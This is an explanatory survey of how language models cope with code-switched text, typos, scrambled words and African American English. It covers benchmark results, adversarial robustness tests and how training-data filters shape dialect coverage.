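Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but people who mix Hindi and English in messages often type both in Latin letters. Romanized Hindi has no standard spelling, so the word for "not" may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi", and a subword tokenizer tends to split the rarer spellings into more pieces. Some romanized words also look like English ones, such as "main" (Hindi for "I") and "the" (Hindi for "were"). A model therefore has to handle irregular spelling and language switching at the same time.

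### The 2020 benchmarks

Two collections let researchers compare models across several mixed-language tasks. *GLUECoS* (Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2020) covers six tasks with English-Hindi and English-Spanish data. *LinCE* (Aguilar, Kar and Solorio, 2020) combines ten datasets for four tasks and adds two more pairs, Nepali with English and Modern Standard Arabic with Egyptian Arabic. Much of the text in both comes from social media, but both also include transcripts of bilingual conversations. The table gives some scores, in accuracy or F1 depending on the task, for multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages and then fine-tuned on each task.

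| Task | Benchmark | Languages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify each word's language | LinCE | Spanish-English | 98.5 |
| Identify each word's language | LinCE | Standard-Egyptian Arabic | 84.1 |
| Label parts of speech | LinCE | Hindi-English | 89.3 |
| Find names | LinCE | Spanish-English | 63.6 |
| Find names | GLUECoS | Hindi-English | 75.0 |
| Judge sentiment (three labels) | LinCE | Spanish-English | 60.2 |
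| Judge sentiment (three labels) | GLUECoS | Hindi-English | 58.2 |
| Answer questions | GLUECoS | Hindi-English | 72.0 |
| Judge whether a statement follows from a conversation (two labels) | GLUECoS | Hindi-English | 61.1 |

Models almost always identified the language of each word correctly, except in Arabic, where the two varieties share many words. They did much worse on tasks that depend on meaning. On the last task in the table, random guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. Khanuja and colleagues also gave multilingual BERT extra training on mixed text, most of it artificial. This raised most scores, by up to 3.3 points, but lowered the question answering score by 4 points. That test had only 63 questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

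The scores don't show how much harm switching does, because neither benchmark has the same items in a single language. Eisenstein reported that finding names was already hard in English tweets. Many of the posts also contain no switching. In LinCE's Spanish-English data, only 38% of the posts for language identification and 26% of those for finding names mix the two languages. *GLUECoS* converted much of its romanized Hindi into Devanagari before testing, so its results depend partly on the converter. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) adds that tweets represent only one type of switching, and concludes that the benchmarks don't give an accurate picture of how well models cope.

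### Accuracy against size

Winata, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2021), in *Are Multilingual Models Effective in Code-Switching?*, asked whether large multilingual models were worth the computing resources they need. They tested models on the five LinCE datasets for finding names and labelling parts of speech. They mainly compared the pretrained models with a small system called hierarchical meta-embeddings, which represents each word by combining ready-made numerical representations of words and word pieces from several languages with representations of the word's letters. The ensemble version trains this system several times and takes a majority vote. The memory column shows how much memory each model needs to process a text of 512 units, excluding the memory needed to store the model itself.

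| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average score | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 565 | 81.0 | 1,541 |
| Meta-embeddings, ensemble | 45 | 79.2 | (not given) |
| XLM-R base | 278 | 78.8 | 597 |
| Meta-embeddings, single | 36 | 77.6 | 155 |
| Multilingual BERT | 177 | 77.1 | 597 |
| English BERT | 108 | 75.8 | (not given) |

The large version of XLM-R, a model trained on web text in 100 languages, scored highest, but it beat the ensemble by less than two points with about 13 times as many parameters. The ensemble also slowed down less on long texts, although the timings excluded its input preparation, which was slower.

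English BERT scored only 1.3 points below multilingual BERT, which suggests that pretraining on many languages contributed little to these scores. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled posts may teach a model to pick out names and verbs from surface cues. If so, the scores are useful for choosing a labelling model but are a poor measure of how well the models understand mixed text.

### The worst mixtures

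Tan and Joty (2021), in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, searched for the mixtures that models handle worst. They used XNLI, a parallel test set in 15 languages with the same task as MNLI, judging how two statements relate. Their stronger method works on an English item in three steps:

1. It aligns the item with its translations to find which foreign phrases correspond to which English ones.
2. At one position in the text, it tries the available foreign phrases and measures the model's error on each version.
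3. It keeps the version with the largest error and moves on to the next position.

These mixtures reduced XLM-R large to 8.2% accuracy. With phrases chosen at random, its accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 79.9% on unmixed text. The unmixed figure averages all 15 languages, and accuracy on the English originals was probably higher, so random mixing may have lowered accuracy by more than five points.

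Much of the damage depended on the program having many languages to choose from. When it could use only Hindi, XLM-R large scored 61.4% on the worst mixtures in Devanagari and 42.0% on the worst in Latin letters. The Latin-letter score is more relevant to Hinglish, which people usually type that way.

Some of the mixtures look plausible. In one, "where the people were traveling to" became "where les gens allaient", and the model no longer recognized that one statement followed from the other. Another item combined English, Russian, Swahili and Chinese. Most people who mix languages use two and tend to keep to one script, while the program normally left each language in its own script. The program also hadn't learned from real conversations in which people switch languages, and it sometimes aligned words incorrectly, often matching "the" with a Chinese possessive particle. The 8.2% is therefore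 a poor guide to accuracy on what bilingual people write.

A model can also get many XNLI items right by checking whether the two statements share words, a shortcut that mixing languages removes. When Tan and Joty put the two statements in different languages, without mixing languages within either one, accuracy for the smaller XLM-R fell from 74.1% to 66.1%. Losing this shortcut probably also explains part of the drop on mixed sentences.

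### Prompted models in 2023

By 2023 many users were prompting general-purpose models instead of fine-tuning their own. *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers* (Zhang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on four tasks. The fine-tuned models in the table have at most 1.2 billion parameters, while the open prompted models have up to 13 billion. ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures how closely a model's wording matches a human-written version.

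| Task | Best fine-tuned | Best open, prompted | GPT-3.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Spanish-English (F1) | 88.2 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| Sentiment, Tamil-English (F1) | 68.3 | 59.4 | 63.2 |
| Translation, Hinglish to English (BLEU) | 31.9 | 19.3 | 27.6 |
| Translation, English to Hinglish (BLEU) | 13.9 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| English summaries of Hinglish chats (ROUGE-L) | 40.1 | 30.7 | 25.1 |
| Language of each word, Hindi-English (F1) | 86.7 | 19.6 | 80.2 |

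Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model trained on many languages isn't necessarily good at text that mixes them. The table supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the small models had thousands of training examples for each task, while the prompted ones had at most five. The small models might have scored higher on plain English too. The very low scores for identifying each word's language are partly due to the output format. The task required a separate label for every word, and BLOOMZ, an open model, put "we the fans" under a single label.

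Two other results are more convincing. The summarization data included an English version of each chat, and the models wrote consistently better summaries from English than from Hinglish. They also largely failed to write Hinglish. The largest open model repeated English sentences almost word for word when told to translate them into Hinglish, even after five worked examples.

### Does the direction of the switch matter?

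In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns in three existing tests of reading comprehension, general knowledge and reasoning about pairs of sentences. One set of experiments put Arabic, German, French or Chinese nouns into English text, and the other put English nouns into text in those four languages. The table shows percent accuracy for the English-Arabic pair.

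| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 | 48 | 35 |
| Allam 7B | 58 | 55 | 52 | 51 |
| Llama 70B | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Qwen 72B | 69 | 65 | 66 | 63 |

Foreign nouns in English text lowered accuracy for every model and language tested. English nouns in text in the other languages usually raised accuracy or left it unchanged. The gain was largest where the model was weakest. On Arabic text, Mistral gained 13 points, while Allam, a model built for Arabic, gained only 1.

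For these four models, both mixtures score between pure English and pure Arabic, as expected if accuracy depends mostly on how much of the text is in the model's better language. The order of the two mixtures varies, so the matrix language seems to matter less than the amount of English.

Replacing about 20% of words at random, regardless of grammar, had a similar effect to replacing nouns, although Mohamed and colleagues had expected ungrammatical switches to do more harm. Llama 70B scored 67% to 68% with random replacements and 66% to 67% with nouns. But nouns carry much of a sentence's content, so replacing them may have offset any advantage of the more natural grammar. Using more languages didn't reliably lower scores either. On the general-knowledge test, Llama 70B scored 70% both with French and German nouns and with nouns from all four languages. Extra languages did so much damage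 in Tan and Joty's experiments because they gave the search more phrases to choose from.

Telling the models that the text was mixed had inconsistent effects. On English text containing Chinese nouns, it raised Qwen 72B's score from 65% to 72%, above its score on ordinary English, but lowered Llama 70B's from 67% to 50%. Changes this large suggest that both the wording of the prompt and the information in it affected the scores. Fine-tuning Llama 8B on mixed sentences recovered 3 to 4 points.

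All of this evidence comes from model-written text, and another model, GPT-4o, judged which generation method was better. People who mix Arabic and English may switch whole phrases or clauses, which replacing nouns doesn't cover.

### Tests in 2026

In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rewrite 1,000 difficult factual questions as mixtures of English with each of 12 other languages. For four of these languages, they made both native-script and romanized versions. Scores fell by about 11% on average across 11 models. GPT-4.1 lost 8% of its score, while the open model GPT-OSS 120B lost 21%, falling from 28.3 to 22.2.

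Romanization had no consistent effect. GPT-4.1 scored 37.4 on Hindi-English questions in either script, while GPT-OSS 120B fell from 23.6 to 19.3 when the Bengali questions were written in Latin letters. Tan and Joty found a large drop, but they tested older models on mixed-language text selected to cause errors, so their result is a poor guide to how models handle ordinary Hinglish today.

Native speakers rated questions with the other language's grammar 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.0 for questions that kept English grammar. The models scored slightly higher on the less natural questions, 14.9 against 14.4 on average, so a benchmark that always keeps English grammar may slightly overstate how well models handle what people write. Mistranslation can make models look worse than they are. Speakers of Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, rated the questions at most 2.7 out of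 5 for preserving the meaning, so some of the errors on those questions may come from the translation.

*Indi-RomCoM*, the source of the loan example, covers romanized mixtures of English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil. Das and colleagues tested 19 models on seven tasks at three levels of mixing. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 68.7% on English to 61.2% at the heaviest level, and Sarvam-30B, a model with dedicated training on Indian languages, fell from 64.2% to 56.1%. Only the Qwen3 models' scores did not fall. Questions at the heaviest level contain more switches, more romanized spelling and more of the Indian language, so the drop can't be attributed to switching alone.

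Comparing a mixture with both of its languages helps to separate these causes, but two studies that did so had very different results. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on factual questions. Accuracy was up to about 50 points lower in an Indian language than in English, but mixed questions came within about 5 points of English. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) found that Hinglish was no easier than Hindi. Llama-3.1 gave answers without made-up content 86.4% of the time in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in Hinglish. The results may differ because of which words were in English. A factual question becomes much easier if the name of the person or place is in the model's better language, but English words elsewhere in the sentence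 may help little. In both studies, the gap between English and the Indian language was much larger than any harm from mixing.

The 2023 conclusion therefore holds only in part. Most current models, including some of the strongest tested, still do worse on mixed-language questions than on English ones. But models usually do at least as well on mixed text as on text in the weaker language, so the newer comparisons give little reason to think that switching is a separate skill they lack. It is less clear whether a small fine-tuned model would still beat a prompted one, because the 2026 tests use different tasks.

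Models have improved most at writing mixed text. The open models of 2023 answered in English alone when asked for Hinglish. In 2026, native speakers rated GPT-5.2's Hindi-English questions 4.9 out of 5 for naturalness when it kept Hindi grammar and used Devanagari. Its French-English questions reached only 3.2 with French grammar. The content of these questions was fixed, so the model only had to choose which words to switch. Fiction also requires a reason for switching, such as a change of speaker or mood. *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models write stories and judged whether each switch suited its context and added something. The models showed real but uneven ability.

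## Did scale and pretraining shrink the gaps?

Typos harm newer models much less than older ones, at least in translation. Dialect gaps have lasted longer. In 2021 tests of one model family, the largest model had over 6,000 times as many parameters as the smallest but about the same relative disadvantage on AAE tweets. Newer models solve many more reasoning problems in AAE than older ones did, but in 2026 GPT-5.5 still scored lower in AAE than in MAE.

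### Three kinds of progress

"Models have become more robust" can mean that scores on varied text rose, that the drop in scores from clean to varied text shrank, or that the gap between groups of users closed. The invented scores below show how the first can happen without the other two.

| Model (invented) | MAE | MAE with typos | AAE | Drop from typos | Dialect gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70 | 60 | 62 | 10 | 8 |
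| New A | 85 | 75 | 77 | 10 | 8 |
| New B | 85 | 83 | 77 | 2 | 8 |

Model A does better than the old model on every kind of text, but typos still lower its score by 10 points, and it still scores 8 points lower on African American English. Typos lower Model B's score only slightly, but its dialect gap is no smaller.

The relative difference in errors can also grow while the gap in points stays the same. The old model makes 30 errors per 100 questions in MAE and 38 in AAE, so AAE speakers get 27% more wrong answers. For both new models the figures are 15 and 23, or 53% more. But any gap in points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, so a small gap on an easy test is weak evidence that a model handles both dialects equally well.

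### Pretraining and unfamiliar sources

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, used seven datasets to measure how much performance dropped when models were tested on a different kind of text. They trained each model for a task on one kind of text, then tested it on that kind and on another. For example, they trained models on short extracts from critics' film reviews (SST-2) and tested them on full-length reviews by the public (IMDb). In other tests, they switched between restaurant reviews for different cuisines, Amazon reviews of different products, text from two news outlets, or telephone conversations and letters.

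The 13 models included a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and several networks built on ready-made representations of single words. The rest were BERT and its relatives, which learn in pretraining to represent words in context. The table compares three of these pretrained models with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence. The first two rows give the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the models' ratings of sentence similarity and human ratings. The other rows give accuracy. Each cell gives the score on the familiar kind of text, then on the unfamiliar kind.

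| Training text → new text | LSTM | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions → image captions | 85.9 → 45.6 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 93.9 → 86.8 | 94.9 → 90.4 |
| Headlines → other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Public's reviews → critics' reviews | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Critics' reviews → public's reviews | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |

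The pretrained models usually lost much less than the LSTM. But another older network, a convolutional one, lost 4.4 points when the reviews changed from critics' to the public's, and BERT base lost the same amount. BERT base still scored 6.5 points higher than the convolutional network on the public's reviews.

Size didn't reduce the drops. BERT large usually scored higher than BERT base on the new text, but it lost as much or more in all four rows. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same with different sizes of ALBERT, another relative of BERT, and contrasted this with image recognition, where larger models had smaller drops. A compressed version of BERT lost 10.2 points when it moved from questions about CNN stories to questions about *Daily Mail* stories, while BERT base lost 6.6. Some of that drop seems to come from the *Daily Mail* questions being harder rather than from the change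 of source, since most models trained on them scored higher on the CNN ones.

More varied pretraining text seems to have helped. RoBERTa had the smallest drop in every row, and it learned from more text, from more sources, than BERT large. Other parts of its training also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because some of the older networks used word representations trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on only about 3 billion.

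A model that can't handle unfamiliar text might at least detect it and pass it to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues treated low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar text and set the threshold to catch 95% of it. At that threshold, the bag-of-words model also flagged 88% of familiar texts, compared with 31% for BERT large and 43% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was worse than BERT large at detecting unfamiliar text, even though its performance dropped less on it.

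None of these tests isolates the effect of typos or dialect. Reviews by the public probably contain more typos than critics' reviews, but they are also much longer. In other tests from the same period, BERT performed much worse on misspelled text, which shows that a model can handle text from a new source and still be sensitive to spelling.

### Typos in translation

*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, by Ben Peters and André Martins, gives the clearest evidence that a drop on noisy text shrank. The paper compares four kinds of system. The OPUS models have 74 to 235 million parameters, and each translates from one language into one other. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and covers 202 languages. Tower, which has 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 are general language models that translate when prompted, although Tower's developers trained it further for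 translation.

Peters and Martins put a typo in between 10% and 100% of the words in a standard translation test. They then fitted a straight line to the loss in COMET, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

COMET points lost ≈ slope × share of words with a typo

The slope is therefore the approximate loss if every word contained a typo. The table shows the results for English to French.

| System | Clean score | Loss: swapped letters | Loss: missing letter | Loss: doubled letter | Loss: neighbouring key |
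|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

The four systems were about a point apart on clean text, so testing only on clean text would have missed nearly all of the improvement. Results were similar in most of the other seven translation directions. Korean to English was an exception for GPT-3.5: swapped letters lowered its score by 20.9 points, compared with 3.8 to 6.8 in the other directions.

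Few people make a typo in every word. The English Reddit comments in *MTNT* have about 2.2 errors per 100 words. At that rate, the fitted line predicts that swapped letters would lower OPUS's score by about 1.5 points and GPT-3.5's by about 0.1. The practical gain for a typical user is therefore small, and people who make many errors benefit most.

Peters and Martins also tested natural spelling. They translated tweets from *MultiLexNorm* in their original and normalized forms and scored the results with COMET-Kiwi, which needs no human translation. From English to German, the original spelling lowered the score by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. Each pair has the same content, so this is also evidence of smaller drops. But COMET-Kiwi tends to give lower scores to informal output, so a system that rewrote everything in standard language could look more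 robust than one that kept the writer's tone.

It is unclear why the newer systems are more robust. The open ones use no technique designed for robustness. Size alone does not explain the difference, although OPUS is by far the smallest system. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB handled swapped letters about as well as the larger version, while M2M, a multilingual system of similar size (1.2 billion parameters), did nearly as badly as OPUS. Something else about how developers built or trained NLLB and M2M must matter.

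The remaining errors may be harder to notice. As Peters and Martins added more typos, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent sentences even when the translations got worse. A reader who doesn't know the source language would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

### GPT-4 and scrambled words

In 2017, Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems produced nearly worthless output when given completely scrambled words. Cao, Kojima and colleagues found in *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) that GPT-4 could read such text almost perfectly. For example, it restored a sentence beginning "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna" to a report that the golfer Jon Rahm had won the 2023 Masters Tournament. Most of the test sentences came from news published between March and August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorized them.

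The first task was to restore the original sentence. Cao and colleagues measured the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and calculated

recovery rate = (distance before − distance after) / distance before

where both distances are from the original sentence. GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95% even when every letter could move.

In the second task, the models answered questions about a scrambled passage. A model can sometimes guess the answer without reading the passage, so Cao and colleagues also tested each model with random letters in place of the words. They then calculated how much of the benefit of the passage remained:

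share kept = (accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) / (accuracy with original text − accuracy with random letters)

GPT-4 kept 87.8% when every word was scrambled. Four other models, including GPT-3.5 and Falcon-180B, did fairly well when each word's first and last letters stayed in place but much worse when all the letters moved. On mathematics problems, scrambling the letters within words lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

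Size alone can't explain this, since Falcon-180B was among the largest open models of the time. Cao and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have learned the ability from a huge amount of text with errors or from practice at repairing damaged text, or that the ability might appear only in very large models. They could not test any of these ideas because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data.

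Scrambled words also differ from typos, because scrambling keeps every letter of a word while hitting the wrong key loses one. Cao and colleagues also left numbers unchanged when they scrambled text. In 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues, even GPT-5.4 lost accuracy to ordinary typos.

### Larger models and AAE tweets

For dialect, an early test of scale came from DeepMind's Gopher project. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, compared models with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters on the two sets of tweets in TwitterAAE. They measured perplexity:

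perplexity = 2^(average number of bits per token)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it was. It was higher on the AAE tweets at every model size. As models grew, it fell on both sets at about the same rate, and Rae and colleagues concluded that the gap did not close.

The conclusion depends on measuring the gap as a ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perplexity falls from 100 to 50 on AAE tweets and from 50 to 25 on the others. The difference halves, from 50 to 25, but AAE tweets still have twice the perplexity, or one more bit per token. Training minimizes a loss equivalent to bits per token, so the ratio is the more natural comparison, and by that measure scale made no difference.

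A year later, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reported a similar gap for OPT, an open model with 175 billion parameters. OPT was the best of the 30 models tested at predicting TwitterAAE, but it needed 40% more bits per byte for the AAE tweets than for the comparison set (2.114 versus 1.506).

### Is it the dialect or the topic?

These comparisons are unmatched, so some of the gap may come from topic. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes that a tweet can count as African American-aligned because of its words as well as its location. Some of those words are dialect, but others are names and subjects more popular in some neighbourhoods than in others. A tweet in MAE about a local rapper could therefore count as African American-aligned, and if it contains unusual names, a model may predict it badly for reasons unrelated to grammar.

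Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found this problem when they applied the same statistical model to web pages. They asked three AAE speakers with training in linguistics to check pages that the model had classified as AAE. Many were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The speakers found features of AAE in 44.7% of the pages that the model rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23.0% of those it rated above 90%. The model learned from tweets and may be more reliable on them, but these results show that it can easily misclassify text as AAE because of its topic.

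Spelling also contributes, partly because short forms raise the number of bits per byte and partly because spelling varies. If speakers write a word in four ways, even a perfect model of AAE can't reliably predict which one comes next, so some gap in prediction could remain however much AAE a model is trained on.

Matching AAE texts with MAE counterparts keeps the topic fixed, but the size of the gap still depends on which texts are chosen. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), GPT-4's gap was largest for tweets from TwitterAAE and among the smallest for transcripts of focus groups, whose mostly college-educated participants seemed to use fewer AAE features.

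### When accuracy and robustness rise together

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* also found that more accurate models tended to be more robust to typos and substituted dialect words. The paper acknowledges that this correlation partly reflects how it measures robustness. Its robustness score is the accuracy on the hardest version of each question, which rises with ordinary accuracy even if the drop in accuracy stays the same, as in the invented example of model A.

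Some of the largest and most accurate models had very large drops in accuracy. TNLG v2, with 530 billion parameters, was the third most accurate model at answering questions about stories, but mild changes such as common misspellings lowered its accuracy from 72.6% to 38.9%. Across all the tests, a model from Anthropic with a tenth as many parameters was among the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Unlike TNLG v2, it had extra training to follow instructions, which may have mattered more than size.

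A gap between groups can also appear only when the text changes. OPT was about 51% accurate at detecting toxic comments, no better than guessing, whether they mentioned Black or white people. On the hardest versions of the comments, accuracy fell to 24.3% for those mentioning white people and 8.8% for those mentioning Black people. The test compares whom the comments mention, not who wrote them. Since OPT had little ability to detect toxicity in the original comments, the low scores mainly show that its guesses were easy to change, especially for comments mentioning Black people.

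The fairness scores for dialect may be too optimistic because they rely on substituted words. In the study by Lin and colleagues, inserting AAE features by rule understated the drop in performance.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

ReDial, the reasoning problems that AAE speakers rewrote, is better for comparing model generations because its items are matched. The table shows how many more errors each OpenAI model made in AAE than in MAE, calculated from the scores reported earlier.

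| Model | MAE | AAE | Gap (points) | Extra errors in AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.2 | 24% |
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | 24% |
| GPT-5.5, step by step | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 35% |

Scores in AAE clearly rose, and GPT-5.5 solved more problems in AAE than GPT-4o did in MAE two years earlier. Whether the gap between AAE and MAE narrowed is much less certain. GPT-5.5's gap is about a point smaller than GPT-4o's, but a difference that small could easily be chance on about 1,200 problems, and the test changed slightly between the studies. GPT-5.5 also has the largest relative difference in errors between AAE and MAE.

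Increasing model size didn't remove the gap either. Yang tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, including Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion. All solved fewer problems in AAE. The gaps also extend beyond accuracy. Every model in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) still showed covert bias in how it rated the people who wrote AAE tweets.

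### What C4's word filter removed

The gap may persist partly because training data contains very little AAE. Developers usually start with a huge collection of web pages and use programs to discard the ones they don't want. C4, a collection used to train Google's T5 models, excluded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list came from a project to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

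In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this filter to see what it had removed. They classified the pages with the statistical model behind TwitterAAE.

| Variety, as classified | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

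Many of the removed pages were harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of them into groups by topic and found only 31% in the largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine or law. The list also matched words regardless of who used them or how, so it removed pages on which Black writers used a reclaimed slur among themselves.

After filtering, only 0.07% of the pages in C4 were classified as African American English (AAE). Deas and colleagues found that the share would have been 0.11% without the filter, so filtering explains little of the scarcity.

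### Whose writing passes a quality filter?

Other filters select pages that resemble text the developers consider good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description. It is a simple classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. It scores a new page's quality as the probability that the page belongs to the first group.

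Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas received higher scores on average. After controlling for the other factors, the average score rose by about one percentage point with each of the following:

- twice the median home value;
- four times as many students;
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree;
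- 14 percentage points more of the population living in urban areas.

These effects are small, and together with school type they explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored about 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

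The filter's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. On essays from an English test for foreign students, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

Gururangan and colleagues found that this filter favors news-like topics and impersonal writing, which would disadvantage most casual writing in any dialect. They did not measure dialect, and school newspapers probably contain little of it.

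### How much AAE do models learn from, and what kind?

*Data Caricatures* measures dialect more directly, in 12 open training collections. The share of pages classified as AAE ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering. These figures are rough, because human checkers found no AAE in many of these pages, and the method would miss a few lines of AAE dialogue in a long MAE story.

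Deas and colleagues then tested 16 modern filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE pages than MAE ones. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, a practice Gururangan and colleagues had criticized. Most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of AAE interviews than to tweets or song lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suggested that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering.

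The AAE that remains isn't typical of how people talk or write. About 12% of the pages in C4 classified as AAE shared sequences of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts in which the three speakers found AAE features, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have a human author, and others were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. The speakers also judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, but that figure is unreliable because they agreed with each other on this no more often than chance.

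The bad-word filter also changed the mix of AAE grammar in C4. The most common feature in the unfiltered version was a missing "is" or "are", as in "he running", which was far less common after filtering. Negative inversion, as in "can't nobody hear you", was very rare in both versions, though many AAE speakers use it.

Models also write African American English differently from its speakers. Dunlap and McCoy compared text by GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma with interviews and tweets. All three models used habitual "be" and negative concord less often than the people did, but Llama and Gemma used "ain't" more often. One would expect this pattern from models that had learned from imitations of the dialect, but the study did not trace it to training data.

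### Does scarcity explain the gap?

Dodge and colleagues wrote that removing minority groups' text from training data would directly cause models to perform poorly on it, but no one trained a model to check this in any of the three studies of training data. Gopher's gap stayed constant across model sizes, which fits their explanation, because all sizes learned from the same kind of data and a larger model can't learn what the data lacks. But the constant gap would fit equally well with AAE tweets covering less predictable topics.

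Yang's study measured the gradient for each text, which is the change to a model's parameters that would make the text more probable. In nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the gradients for the AAE and MAE versions of the same ReDial problem were less alike than the gradients for two unrelated MAE problems. If models learned mainly about content, the two versions of the same problem would have had more similar gradients. The result suggests that much of what a model learns from an MAE text may not carry over to AAE.

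The models don't seem to treat the two versions as unrelated in meaning. A separate program that compares meanings rated the similarity of AAE tweets to their MAE versions at 0.92 on average, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Gradients depend on every word the model has to predict, and two MAE problems share a lot of ordinary phrasing, so some of the difference is unsurprising. Yang did not test whether models with less similar gradients had larger gaps in accuracy.

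The best evidence that data matters is that Ziems and colleagues recovered lost performance by fine-tuning RoBERTa on dialect questions, though a program generated the questions. None of these studies pretrained otherwise identical models on different amounts of genuine AAE to see whether pretraining data has a similar effect.

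## What makes a model more robust to variation?

Different kinds of variation need different remedies. Correcting spelling, or building a model that reads letters instead of word pieces, helps with misspellings but does little for dialect grammar. Training on dialect text helps with dialect, though most of the evidence comes from text that a program converted into dialect. Each of these methods requires more computing or data, or reduces accuracy on clean text.

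| Approach | What it changes | Main cost | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the input | The text that reaches the model | Some correct words get replaced | Misspellings, including deliberate attacks |
| Change the units | How the model divides up text | More computing, in training or in use | Odd capitals and repeated letters; typos to a lesser extent |
| Train on noisy text | The training examples | Sometimes accuracy on clean text | Errors like those in the training text |
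| Add dialect adapters | Small parts added to the model | Examples of each dialect or grammar rule | Dialect grammar |

### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a separate word recognizer in front of BERT. It uses the whole sentence to predict the intended word at each position, then passes its predictions to BERT.

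They tested it on film reviews that BERT had to classify as positive or negative. An attack program tried one edit after another until BERT's answer changed. It could swap, drop, add or mistype a letter, but it left the first and last letters of each word alone and skipped very short words. The table shows BERT's accuracy with different defences.

| Defence | No typos | One chosen typo | Two chosen typos |
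|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on random typos | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on typos that had caused errors | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Open-source spelling checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
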